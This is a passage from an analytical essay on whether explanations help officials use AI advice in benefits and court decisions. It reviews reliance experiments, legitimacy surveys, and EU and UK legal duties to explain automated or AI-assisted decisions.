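An agency could instead make officers think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied such "cognitive forcing", which includes making people decide first or wait for the AI's answer. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, it made people accept less wrong advice but also less right advice, and people performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Deciding first doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice, since all the physicians who gave up right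 answers for well-cited wrong ones had decided first.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) also proposes keeping the two judgments apart and combining them with a formula. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, say it is well documented that such combinations can outperform both the person and the AI. The person doesn't receive the AI's judgment as advice, so they don't have to understand it. But if the formula turns the officer's "pay" and the model's "refuse" into a refusal, the officer no longer makes the decision, and the agency has to explain the formula.

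Telling people how reliable the AI is has had mixed results. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the accuracy people lose by relying on the AI too much or too little overall from the accuracy they lose by relying on it in the wrong cases. In a reanalysis of an earlier hotel-review experiment, stating the model's accuracy reduced the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases more than a heatmap of influential words did. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing how confident the AI was. In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman reports, people told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and people told that it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time.

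Training people to use AI can make them perform worse with it. Buijsman also reports an experiment in which 758 management consultants did business tasks, some with GPT-4. On a problem where GPT-4 lacked important context, consultants who used it did 23% worse than those who worked alone. Those who had received a short training in using it did 29% worse, and those without training did 16% worse. Buijsman suspects that the trained consultants copied its answers more readily. Training on GPT-4's typical mistakes might have worked better than training on how to get the most out of it.

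Feedback, which tells people the right answer after each case, seems to be the most promising addition to explanations. Berger and colleagues went back to the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and compared results with and without feedback. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both, they did 0.30 better, though the true figure could be zero or slightly negative. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. People may need to see many explanations turn out right or wrong before they can tell good ones from bad ones.

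None of those experiments assigned feedback at random, and only ten of the papers included any, so something else about those ten might explain the difference. If Berger and colleagues are right, a benefits office has a problem, because an officer who wrongly refuses an honest claimant may never find out, particularly if the claimant gives up. The agency would have to investigate a sample of decisions thoroughly and tell officers the results.

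### Did the explanations explain anything?

The null results may have occurred because the methods researchers tested didn't explain the systems. Buijsman finds this more plausible than the obvious reading, which is that explanations don't help people use advice. In several studies, people who saw how much each feature counted, or what change would have altered the result, were no better at predicting what the system would do with a new case, though someone who understood the system should be. If the people in these studies didn't understand the AI, we can learn little from the results about whether understanding it would help them use its advice.

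This is a fair point about feature attributions, especially since different methods can give conflicting accounts of the same score. But if every explanation that failed to help people counted as no explanation, no experiment could count against the claim. Buijsman avoids this problem by using a separate test of understanding. A useful experiment would therefore give people a model simple enough to read, confirm that they can predict its scores, and see whether they then reject more of its mistakes.

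Explanations might not help people use advice well. An officer could learn in a minute a rule that adds points for late reports and changes of address, predict every score, and still have no idea which of the flagged claimants are honest. Understanding the rule helps the officer spot a mistake only in combination with knowledge that the rule leaves out, such as why a claimant moved.

Some evidence from judges suggests that outside knowledge matters. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes a 2025 study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than an algorithm recommended. Adding details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, improved the researchers' predictions of these judges' decisions but worsened their predictions for the weaker judges. Perhaps the better judges were better at picking out what was relevant in the file, though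 62 judges is a small sample for that conclusion.

It also helps to explain the many failures with hotel reviews. People barely beat chance at spotting fake ones, so if an AI highlights the word "luxurious", they can't tell whether fake reviewers favour it. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would help them little. Doctors, judges and experienced caseworkers have more knowledge with which to judge an explanation, which is the best reason to hope that explanations would help professionals more than they have helped volunteers.

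Under either reading, an agency buying a system today has to test whether putting a feature list beside a score leads its officers to reject more of the wrong scores. It can't assume that the list will make them good supervisors of the model.

### From paid volunteers to officials

Most of these experiments were very different from decision-making in a benefits office. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants about €6 plus 12 cents for each right answer, and mistaking a fake review for a real one harmed nobody.

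Officials have more at stake, and the maze studies suggest that people check more when a right answer is worth more to them. But an official may personally gain more from speed than from accuracy. For example, an officer with 40 claims to clear by five o'clock loses more by checking slowly than by wrongly refusing someone who never appeals.

Professional skill only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Real systems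 may well be wrong less often, so the experiment shows how much wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

Trust may discourage checking. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted the AI more followed its advice more and looked less at the underlying evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations were modest, and they don't establish whether the trust or the behavior came first. Still, if an agency adds explanations to make its officers trust a model, those officers could check it less.

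Neither the recruiter experiment nor the trials in Dane County and Utah varied whether people got an explanation. The recruiter experiment varied how accurate the AI was, and the trials varied whether judges saw a recommendation. The doctors' experiments come closer to testing explanations, but they used written cases with known answers. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) warn in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that when the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, a rise in their accuracy doesn't show that they exercised judgment, because they can improve just by always following its suggestions.

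Experiments with volunteers can still show how a failure happens. If volunteers stop checking mazes when checking is tedious, officials with long queues probably do too. But these experiments can't predict how many wrongful refusals a particular explanation would prevent in a particular office.

The experiments also don't measure legitimacy. They all count right answers or measure how people respond to right and wrong advice. An officer who caught all of the model's mistakes could still be applying a rule that nobody had authority to make, and claimants could still have no way to answer the case against them. An explanation that didn't improve the officer's accuracy might also be what a claimant needed to show that a report the model had counted as late arrived on time.

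## Surveys and vignette studies: whether explanation makes decisions seem legitimate

People who get reasons for a refusal may accept it more readily, whether or not the reasons help them challenge it. In 2020 Karl de Fine Licht and Jenny de Fine Licht argued that explanations are the key to making public decisions that involve AI seem legitimate. They recommended limited transparency, in which authorities justify their decisions instead of publishing everything about how they reach them. Later experiments mostly support their argument, since people usually rate decisions as fairer when they come with reasons. But even an empty reason has part of this effect, so a rise in perceived legitimacy is weak evidence that an explanation was informative.

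### Losing in court with AI involved

According to a November 2026 ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked (a process explanation), another got an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third got no explanation.

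Participants answered on seven-point scales. Their confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and their emotional trust in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the process explanation and to 4.33 with the outcome explanation. These changes are substantial, though the release includes no standard deviations to compare them with. Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal was above the scale's midpoint.

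The two kinds of explanation reduced the intention to appeal by almost the same amount, which is odd if people were using them to judge the ruling. A general explanation of how the AI works contains nothing about the litigant's own case. It might give the litigant some reason to accept the ruling if it showed that the system was usually right, but an explanation of the actual recommendation should be much more informative.

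The researchers think explanations build trust by making people feel that the process is fair and, above all, that the court respects them. Perceived respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. That figure is less certain than the difference between the groups, because participants reported both respect and trust themselves, and someone who already trusts a court may be more likely to say it was respectful.

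### Officials and machines

The Dublin release includes no comparison with a judge working alone, so it doesn't show whether people want explanations more when AI is involved. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) compared human decisions with fully automated ones. The study recruited 4,250 people in Germany, matched to the population by age, gender and education. Each participant read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a student applying for a master's degree. The official letter either carried a human signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

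The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, one version gave no reasons, another said only that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations", and a third set out the general criteria, such as capacity and distance from home. The two most specific versions added either that the chosen centres were full or that the mother could have got a place if she had considered centres further away. Participants then rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings.

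| Reasons in the letter | Gain in perceived fairness, signed letter | Gain in perceived fairness, automated letter |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| What caused the result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Gains are measured in points on a seven-point scale, relative to a letter that gave no reasons. When an official signed the letter, the empty sentence about regulations produced nearly half the gain of a specific reason. In the university case, it produced a larger gain than a statement of the real criteria and about the same gain as the specific reasons. The empty sentence was less effective when a machine had decided, but it still helped.

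Without reasons, participants rated automated decisions 0.58 points less fair than human ones. Specific reasons cut the difference to about 0.2, which was not statistically significant in the asylum and university cases. Only a signature marked a decision as human, so when the agency gave no reasons, the signature alone accounted for the 0.58-point difference. In the invented benefits office, officers signed all 97 refusals although the score had changed 57 of the outcomes. People who saw only the signed letters would presumably have rated these refusals as fully human decisions.

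Participants also could not tell whether the reasons were true. Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons and attributed the same ones to officials and machines, and no real decision system produced them. That was sensible in an experiment about perceptions, but a vendor's unfaithful explanation would probably have raised the ratings just as much if it sounded equally specific.

### Help from AI compared with automation

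People seem to distinguish AI that assists human decision-makers from AI that replaces them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich. Participants saw AI as less legitimate than human decision-makers overall, but more legitimate when it supported people than when it replaced them. They consistently regarded fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate. Henning and Langenbach cite earlier work in which more human oversight made automated public decisions seem fairer. But they also mention studies of traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement in which participants preferred the automated procedure.

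None of these results shows whether reasons matter more or less when AI only assists. The Dublin researchers tested explanations only for assisted rulings, while Henning and Langenbach compared officials with full automation and did not test officials assisted by AI. Specific reasons helped automated decisions more than human ones, so a reasonable but untested guess is that their effect on assisted decisions falls somewhere in between.

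### Winning, losing and being told why

Reasons can raise perceived legitimacy even among people who lose. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as fair. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested this with a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and a display shows those experiences next to predicted support for the policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display increased perceived legitimacy and trust, although every participant met decisions that went against their stated preferences. Participants learned about other people's lives, not about how the AI worked. The experiment also concerned collective policy choices, where losing is easier to accept than it is in a claim for emergency support.

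Everybody in that experiment lost, so it can't show whether losing matters more than understanding why. Neither can the Dublin study, which included only unfavourable rulings. At least one experiment that varied both outcome and transparency found that whether people got what they wanted had the strongest influence on perceived fairness, and that transparency had no overall effect. Henning and Langenbach's ratings suggest why the two are hard to separate. Participants' ratings of how fair the result was and how fair the treatment was had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Many people may decide whether they like a decision and then answer both questions accordingly.

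Explanation helps decisions seem legitimate to the people who lost, who are the ones who might appeal. But it is probably not the deciding factor in whether decisions seem legitimate.

### Why feeling respected might matter

Henning and Langenbach cite work by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others suggesting that people are more likely to obey the law and cooperate with officials if they think procedures are fair. This gives any agency, honest or dishonest, a practical reason to *seem* fair.

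Relational procedural justice, one of the approaches that Metikoš and van Domselaar examine for AI in courts, suggests a moral case for taking litigants' perceptions seriously. The way a court treats people shows them where they stand in their community. If a judge dismisses a woman's case without explanation, she has reason to think that she doesn't count for much, and she has been wronged even if the ruling was correct. A court that privately took great care over her case but left her certain that nobody had read it would still have failed to show her the respect it owed her. On this view, when litigants report that a process treated them with contempt, they are reporting part of what is wrong with it.

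The argument gives courts a reason to make real respect visible, but it doesn't support making people feel respected by other means. One test is whether people would still feel respected if they knew how the letter was written. A claimant probably would if she learned that an officer had read her file and checked with her landlord, but probably not if she learned that the agency had added "in accordance with the applicable regulations" because the phrase tested well.

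Decision-makers can show respect by giving people a hearing as well as by giving them reasons. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked whether people would reject a robot judge as procedurally unfair. Henning and Langenbach cite the work as evidence that a right to a hearing makes automated procedures seem fairer. Unlike a letter giving reasons, a hearing lets the litigant say that the facts are wrong.

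### What a fall in appeals could mean

The Dublin researchers say courts can use explanations to strengthen trust. Wasserman Rozen and her colleagues think machine-made explanations mainly strengthen the decision-maker's authority, so they would see the same result as a danger. People were also less likely to intend to appeal, which fits both views. Some litigants may have understood that they had no case, while others may have had a good case but not pursued it because they felt well treated.

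An invented example shows why it matters who stops appealing. Suppose a benefits agency refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. Without an explanation, half of the refused claimants appeal, because they can't tell whether the refusal was right. The agency then tries two new letters, each of which cuts appeals from 500 to 300.

| Letter (invented figures) | Appeals by the 800 rightly refused | Appeals by the 200 wrongly refused | Total appeals | Wrongly refused who don't appeal |
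|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 400 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Informative letter | 140 | 160 | 300 | 40 |
| Calming letter | 240 | 60 | 300 | 140 |

The informative letter spares 260 people a hopeless appeal and prompts another 60 to claim money they are entitled to. The calming letter persuades 40 people to give up even though they have a good case. The two letters could still score the same on a survey that measured only trust and the average intention to appeal.

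The loss extends beyond those 40 people. Appeals are one way an agency finds out that a rule is faulty, so when fewer people appeal, later claimants may suffer from the same mistake. An agency that sent a calming letter would also see its appeals fall and might conclude that its decisions had improved.

An agency could learn more from the share of appeals that succeed. If appeal panels always reached the right answer, 20% of appeals would succeed without an explanation, 20% with the calming letter, and 53% with the informative one. Real panels make mistakes, and some claimants with a good case can't prove it, so the success rate is only a clue. Still, an agency that has just rewritten its letters should worry if appeals fall and the success rate doesn't rise.

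### Testing whether an explanation informs or calms

To tell the two effects apart, researchers would have to vary whether the decision was wrong. Participants could play refused claimants and each receive a small case file. In half the files the refusal would be correct. In the other half the agency would have made a mistake that a careful reader could find, such as counting a report as late when a dated receipt shows that it arrived on time. Each participant would then get one of four letters at random:

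- a refusal with no reasons
- a refusal under the "applicable regulations"
- a refusal that names the late report and gives its date
- a refusal that truthfully cites a missing document but omits the fraud score that settled the matter

Participants should have money at stake, because ticking "I would appeal" has no consequences for them. They might pay 50p to appeal and receive £1 if the refusal was wrong, so that appealing is worthwhile only if they think the refusal is probably wrong. The main measure is the difference between the appeal rates for wrong and correct refusals. A letter that widens this difference informs people, while one that lowers both rates equally only calms them. The fourth letter tests the case that should worry a benefits agency most, because every word in it is true. Researchers could repeat the experiment with letters that describe the decision as human, AI-assisted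 or automated, which would also fill the gap left by the earlier studies.

The same experiment would show whether people judge a process less fair when an explanation reveals a bad reason for the decision. A good explanation should make a bad decision look worse. If a claimant learns that her score rose because she moved three times to escape a violent partner, she should think less of the process. The daycare letters couldn't test this, because a full daycare centre is a good reason for not offering a place. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes a survey experiment that comes closer. Some respondents read about the benefits of using AI in welfare, tax or bail decisions, and others also read that people might not be able to contest such decisions fully. The researchers expected the warning to lower trust in government and people's sense of control. If the warning was accurate,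 lower trust would be the right response, but an agency that judged its leaflets by how much people trusted it after reading them would cut the warning.

Studies of imaginary claimants can't fully answer the question. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), an evidence review, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting. An agency could study real claimants without unethically refusing anyone by mistake on purpose, because it already makes some mistakes. It could send refused claimants either its existing letter or a fuller one at random, then have new officers decide a random sample of the claims again without seeing the first decision or the score. The sample would have to include claimants who never appealed, since a calming letter would harm people by dissuading them from challenging a wrong refusal. The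 agency would also have to pay everyone it found it had wrongly refused, which may be one reason agencies prefer to measure trust.

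## Legal evidence: what statutes and courts require

A claimant who gets a letter meant to calm them may have a legal right to a better explanation. Under EU and UK data protection law, that usually depends on whether a machine or a person made the decision. People have fairly strong rights to information about automated decisions, but they lose most of those rights if an official genuinely made the decision with a machine's help. Newer EU rules also cover some advisory systems. English public law applies to officials whether or not they use AI, but it requires them to explain less than a claimant might expect.

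These rules show what legislators and judges have been willing to demand, but they can't show whether it is wrong to rely on unexplained advice. A parliament may refuse people a right they deserve because it would be expensive to honour.

### Rules for automated decisions

In 1978 France barred its courts from assessing people's behaviour solely by automated processing. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the present EU rule to that law. Computer programs in 1978 mostly followed rules that people had written, so the French legislators were presumably worried about losing the human judge, not about models that nobody could interpret. That may be why the rules that grew out of their law deal poorly with opaque advice.

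Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a benefit or a loan. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) also lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

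Lawyers have argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have an individual decision explained. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation. One of the GDPR's recitals does, but recitals set out the law's aims and aren't binding by themselves. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), many scholars doubt that such a right would be effective, partly because the rules leave out so many decisions. For example, Article 22 doesn't apply if a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation and does more than rubber-stamp it.

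Two cases about credit checks have since made the GDPR rules much stronger. In the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision. The lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, so the applicant had no one to get an explanation from. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency in that position owes the applicant information about the score, even if an employee of the lender signed the refusal.

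In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must put its claim to a regulator or a court rather than simply refuse to answer. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave the credit agency four weeks to comply.

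The words "actually applied" rule out a reason that somebody thought of afterwards, even a respectable one. They may also rule out some explanations that are true but selective. Under the invented points rule, a letter could correctly tell the claimant that one fewer late report would have avoided the flag, but omit that moving house added 15 points, which is one of the principles the agency applied. On the most natural reading of the judgment, that letter would not meet the requirement.

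An agency that cannot find out how its model treats changes of address would struggle to comply. The judgment therefore gives organisations a reason to use models whose general behaviour they can describe, but no reason to trace every calculation. However, they can also avoid the duty by making sure a person makes the decision.

British law now differs from the EU's. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that Article 22C of the UK's version of the GDPR has applied since 5 February 2026. Organisations that make significant automated decisions about people must give them information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. With these safeguards, the law now generally permits such decisions, except where they use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. None of the Article 22C rights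 applies if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. "Information about the decision" is also vaguer than "the procedure and principles actually applied". British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet judgment but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

### Rules that also cover advice

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act applies whether or not a decision is automated. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in reaching it and of "the main elements of the decision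 taken".

The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses commissioned by Austria's social affairs ministry, concludes that Article 86 covers human decisions made with AI, provided the AI's output was relevant to the decision and not merely subordinate. According to the manual, a credit agency will probably owe the explanation itself when someone else uses its score to help make a decision, much as in the SCHUFA case. The manual warns that courts may disagree, and that Article 86 does not specify in detail what companies must disclose.

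In the invented benefits office, a letter that cites the missing tenancy agreement and omits the fraud score would surely fail this standard, since it doesn't mention the AI system. The agency would have to explain how the score affected the decision, though probably not why the score was 87. This may be difficult, because to answer a claimant honestly, the agency would first need to find out whether this was one of the 57 refusals that the score had changed.

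Górski, who wants a broad reading of the word "explanation", points out that legislators added Article 86 late in the drafting. The article's right to an explanation applies only where no other EU law already provides one, and EU or national law can restrict it. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt, as are some systems that do only preparatory or narrow procedural work. A system that profiles people, such as a fraud-scoring system, can't use the exemption for preparatory or procedural work.

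The start date is also unclear. Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU had published an amending law on 24 July, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) does not change Article 86, but it postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so nobody can use the right yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to a list of systems, and that list already exists.

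Even if the applicant is right, Article 86 will not apply to many systems. The amended Act exempts a system that was on the market or in use before the postponed rules begin, unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of an old design, so an employer could buy a hiring tool in 2029 and owe rejected applicants no explanation under Article 86, provided the vendor had first sold that version in 2026. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030.

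The same law postponed the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them. A claimant who doesn't know about the score is unlikely to ask what role it played.

Borrowers have stronger protection under the EU's recast Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026. It covers every creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data. Applicants can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask for a review. Because "involves" is much wider than "solely", the lender must explain the assessment on request even when an employee has reviewed the application carefully and treated the score as one of many considerations.

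EU legislators have twice rejected the idea that having a human decision-maker removes the need to explain the machine's part. They have not, however, made explainability a necessary condition for AI advice to be legitimate. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to ask about AI advice, but it doesn't forbid organisations from using advice that nobody can trace through the model.

### Giving reasons in English public law

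When English courts review the decisions of public bodies, known as judicial review, they usually ask whether an official followed a fair procedure and stayed within the law, not whether the decision was the best one. Sales says that officials have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions. A statute may impose one, and courts usually infer one when a decision resembles a judge's or when fairness requires it. In *Doody*, for instance, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary setting a prisoner's tariff must show "how his mind is working".

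A duty of this kind applies to the official's reasoning, whoever or whatever gave the advice. If the Home Secretary had relied on a risk score, an honest account of his reasoning would have to mention it. But "the score was high" might not be an adequate reason, because the prisoner would learn what persuaded the minister without learning whether it should have.

When officials have to give reasons at the time of a decision, courts generally don't let them add new ones after somebody challenges it, because even an honest official may be tempted to rationalise. If officials gave no reasons, courts sometimes accept a later explanation. Sales thinks courts should in principle be readier to accept one from a body that uses automated systems, since having to give reasons at the time may make such systems much slower. He thinks judges should still scrutinise the explanation closely, especially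 if the official responsible can't explain why the system reached its result.

The technical evidence is a reason to be stricter than that. An explanation program can produce a plausible account that doesn't match the model, even though it has no motive to save face. A later explanation deserves more trust if the agency saved the inputs, score and model version from the day of the decision, so that an expert can rerun the case. That should be feasible, and Sales himself lists a good audit trail among the potential benefits of automation.

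Sales also describes the difficulty of bringing a challenge. Judicial review normally relies on written evidence, with no general right to see the other side's documents. A claimant challenging a fraud model might need its code, an expert to interpret it and permission to cross-examine the agency's expert, and would normally have three months to start the claim. Sales suggests that courts should extend the deadline in suitable cases, and that public bodies should disclose how a system works before the claim begins. Where there are signs of a systemic fault, he would consider making the public body explain the system's operation and results beyond the individual case, because only the public body has that information.

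That last suggestion could help claimants more than another right to a letter. In the cases Stewart collected, people who couldn't say anything specific about a system almost never won. But a claimant would still need some sign of a systemic fault before the burden shifted, and that is hard to find when they can see only their own refusal.

### Who may decide

If Parliament gives a decision to a particular person, that person may not delegate it, but in *Carltona* the courts accepted that officials could take decisions in their minister's name. Butler doubts that the rule against delegation works for algorithms and considers how judges would have to change it.

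Sales warns against assuming that *Carltona* extends from officials to software. He sees much less of a problem if AI only helps a person who is actively deciding. Courts allow officials to take advice as long as the adviser doesn't dictate the decision. In *Lavender*, for example, a housing minister lost in court because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide whether a company could dig for gravel. A benefits office that told its officers to refuse every claim with a score above 70 would be doing much the same thing. It would also be "fettering" its discretion, which means applying a policy so rigidly that nobody considers the individual case.

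According to Sales, using AI could be lawful if the human decision-maker can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. An officer could meet all these conditions without knowing why the system gave a particular score. The Information Commissioner's draft guidance is stricter and expects the person to understand the system's logic and limits. American judges have also had to decide when using such systems is lawful, notably in *State v. Loomis*.

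Even a strict rule against delegation would protect claimants only from having the wrong party decide. In Lazar's terms, it covers "who" decides but not "how". A minister who personally refused every claim without ever giving reasons would comply with the rule.

### The duty to inquire

Huq thinks an older case already limits officials' reliance on AI advice. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside decided to keep its grammar schools, which meant choosing pupils for them before the school year began. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to go ahead with the comprehensive schools its predecessor had planned. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker has to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary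 knew about the teachers' threat but had never established whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without their help.

Huq argues that when AI materially influences an official's decision, reasonable inquiry should include whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much the official must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the system. A year earlier, Sales had suggested more narrowly that a *Tameside*-style duty could require a public body to examine the risk of bias in a system it chooses.

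Both of Lord Diplock's requirements apply to the fraud score. If an agency tested its model only as a way of choosing which claims to check, it has established only whether a claim is worth a closer look. An officer who uses the score to refuse a claim has asked the wrong question, because refusal depends on whether the claimant is entitled to the money. If the officer treats a score of 87 as an 87% chance of fraud, and nobody has checked that about 87% of claims with that score are fraudulent, the agency hasn't taken reasonable steps either.

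This duty requires the agency to know that a tool is fit for its purpose, but not to explain the tool's outputs. The agency doesn't have to find out why one claimant scored 87, or write to that claimant at all. It could do everything Huq wants with an inscrutable model, but would be in breach if it relied heavily on a simple points rule it had never tested. In that respect the duty is close to what London and other reliabilists want from doctors.

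It is also a weak duty, because the public body decides how far to inquire. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a dispute about where to rebury Richard III, the court said that even if further inquiries would have been sensible, judges should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whose textbook Huq discusses, questions whether that standard is sufficient for AI and suggests stricter review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, since the more an official relies on a system, the more irrational it is to know nothing about it.

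Huq's answer deals with agencies that made no inquiries. Craig's concern seems more pressing for an agency that read "90% accurate" in the vendor's brochure and asked nothing further. A judge who has to defer to the agency's view of how much to ask might accept that.

The Court of Appeal has already gone further where a specific statute applied. *Bridges* (2020) concerned facial recognition software that South Wales Police used to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Officers checked each match before acting on it. The court held that the force had breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's commercial secrecy did not excuse this failure, and the officers' checks did not fulfil the duty. Although the ruling was about equality law rather than *Tameside*, it shows that judges can require a public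 body to investigate its software even when a person makes every decision.

### Adding a human to avoid the duties

| Rule | Trigger | What must be explained | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) | A significant, solely automated decision, including a score on which someone else draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied | The person, on request |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | The person |
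| AI Act, Article 86 | An adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person, on request |
| Consumer Credit Directive | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect | The applicant, on request |
| English duty to give reasons | A statute, a judge-like decision or the demands of fairness | The decision-maker's reasons | The person |
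| English duty to inquire, as Huq reads it | A public decision that AI materially influences | Nothing to the person; the public body must learn whether the tool is suitable and reliable | The court, if someone sues |

An organisation can avoid the duties in the first two rows by having a person make the decision. The law intends this if the person does it properly, but pretending takes much less time. If an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, spending 20 minutes on each would take more than 33,000 hours, the work of about 20 full-time staff. A clerk who approved each output in ten seconds could finish in under 280 hours, or about seven and a half weeks.

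The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this problem in guidelines from 2017, which Rijo quotes, where they said that human involvement had to be more than "a token review". But an outsider can't easily tell a token review from a real one, and the best-known enforcement case doesn't show how, because the regulator found no human involvement to assess.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding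 against Uber to the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the process.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company strongly disagreed with the decision and said its policies included human reviews. The fine was the second-largest ever issued under the GDPR, so it gives other companies a strong reason to put a person in the process, but much less guidance about what that person has to do.

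The SCHUFA judgment limits the trick by holding that the credit agency has already made an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on its score. A clerk at the lender can't undo that by signing the refusal. But it is hard to show how strongly a lender draws on a score. In SCHUFA's case, the German court that referred the dispute had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. Such evidence can mislead. A court that counted refusals would probably conclude that the invented strict office relied strongly on the score, though it changed nothing there, and miss the sceptical office, where it changed 55 outcomes.

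The SCHUFA case also involved two organisations, and the court was partly concerned that the applicant would otherwise get no explanation from either. A benefits agency that built its own model could argue that its claimants don't face this problem, because it runs the model and employs the officer. That argument shouldn't succeed if the score determines the outcome of the claim, but the court didn't address it directly.

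UK courts needn't follow SCHUFA, but when the agency judges whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, it has to consider how far it relied on profiling to reach that decision. A court could use that provision to reach a result similar to SCHUFA's.

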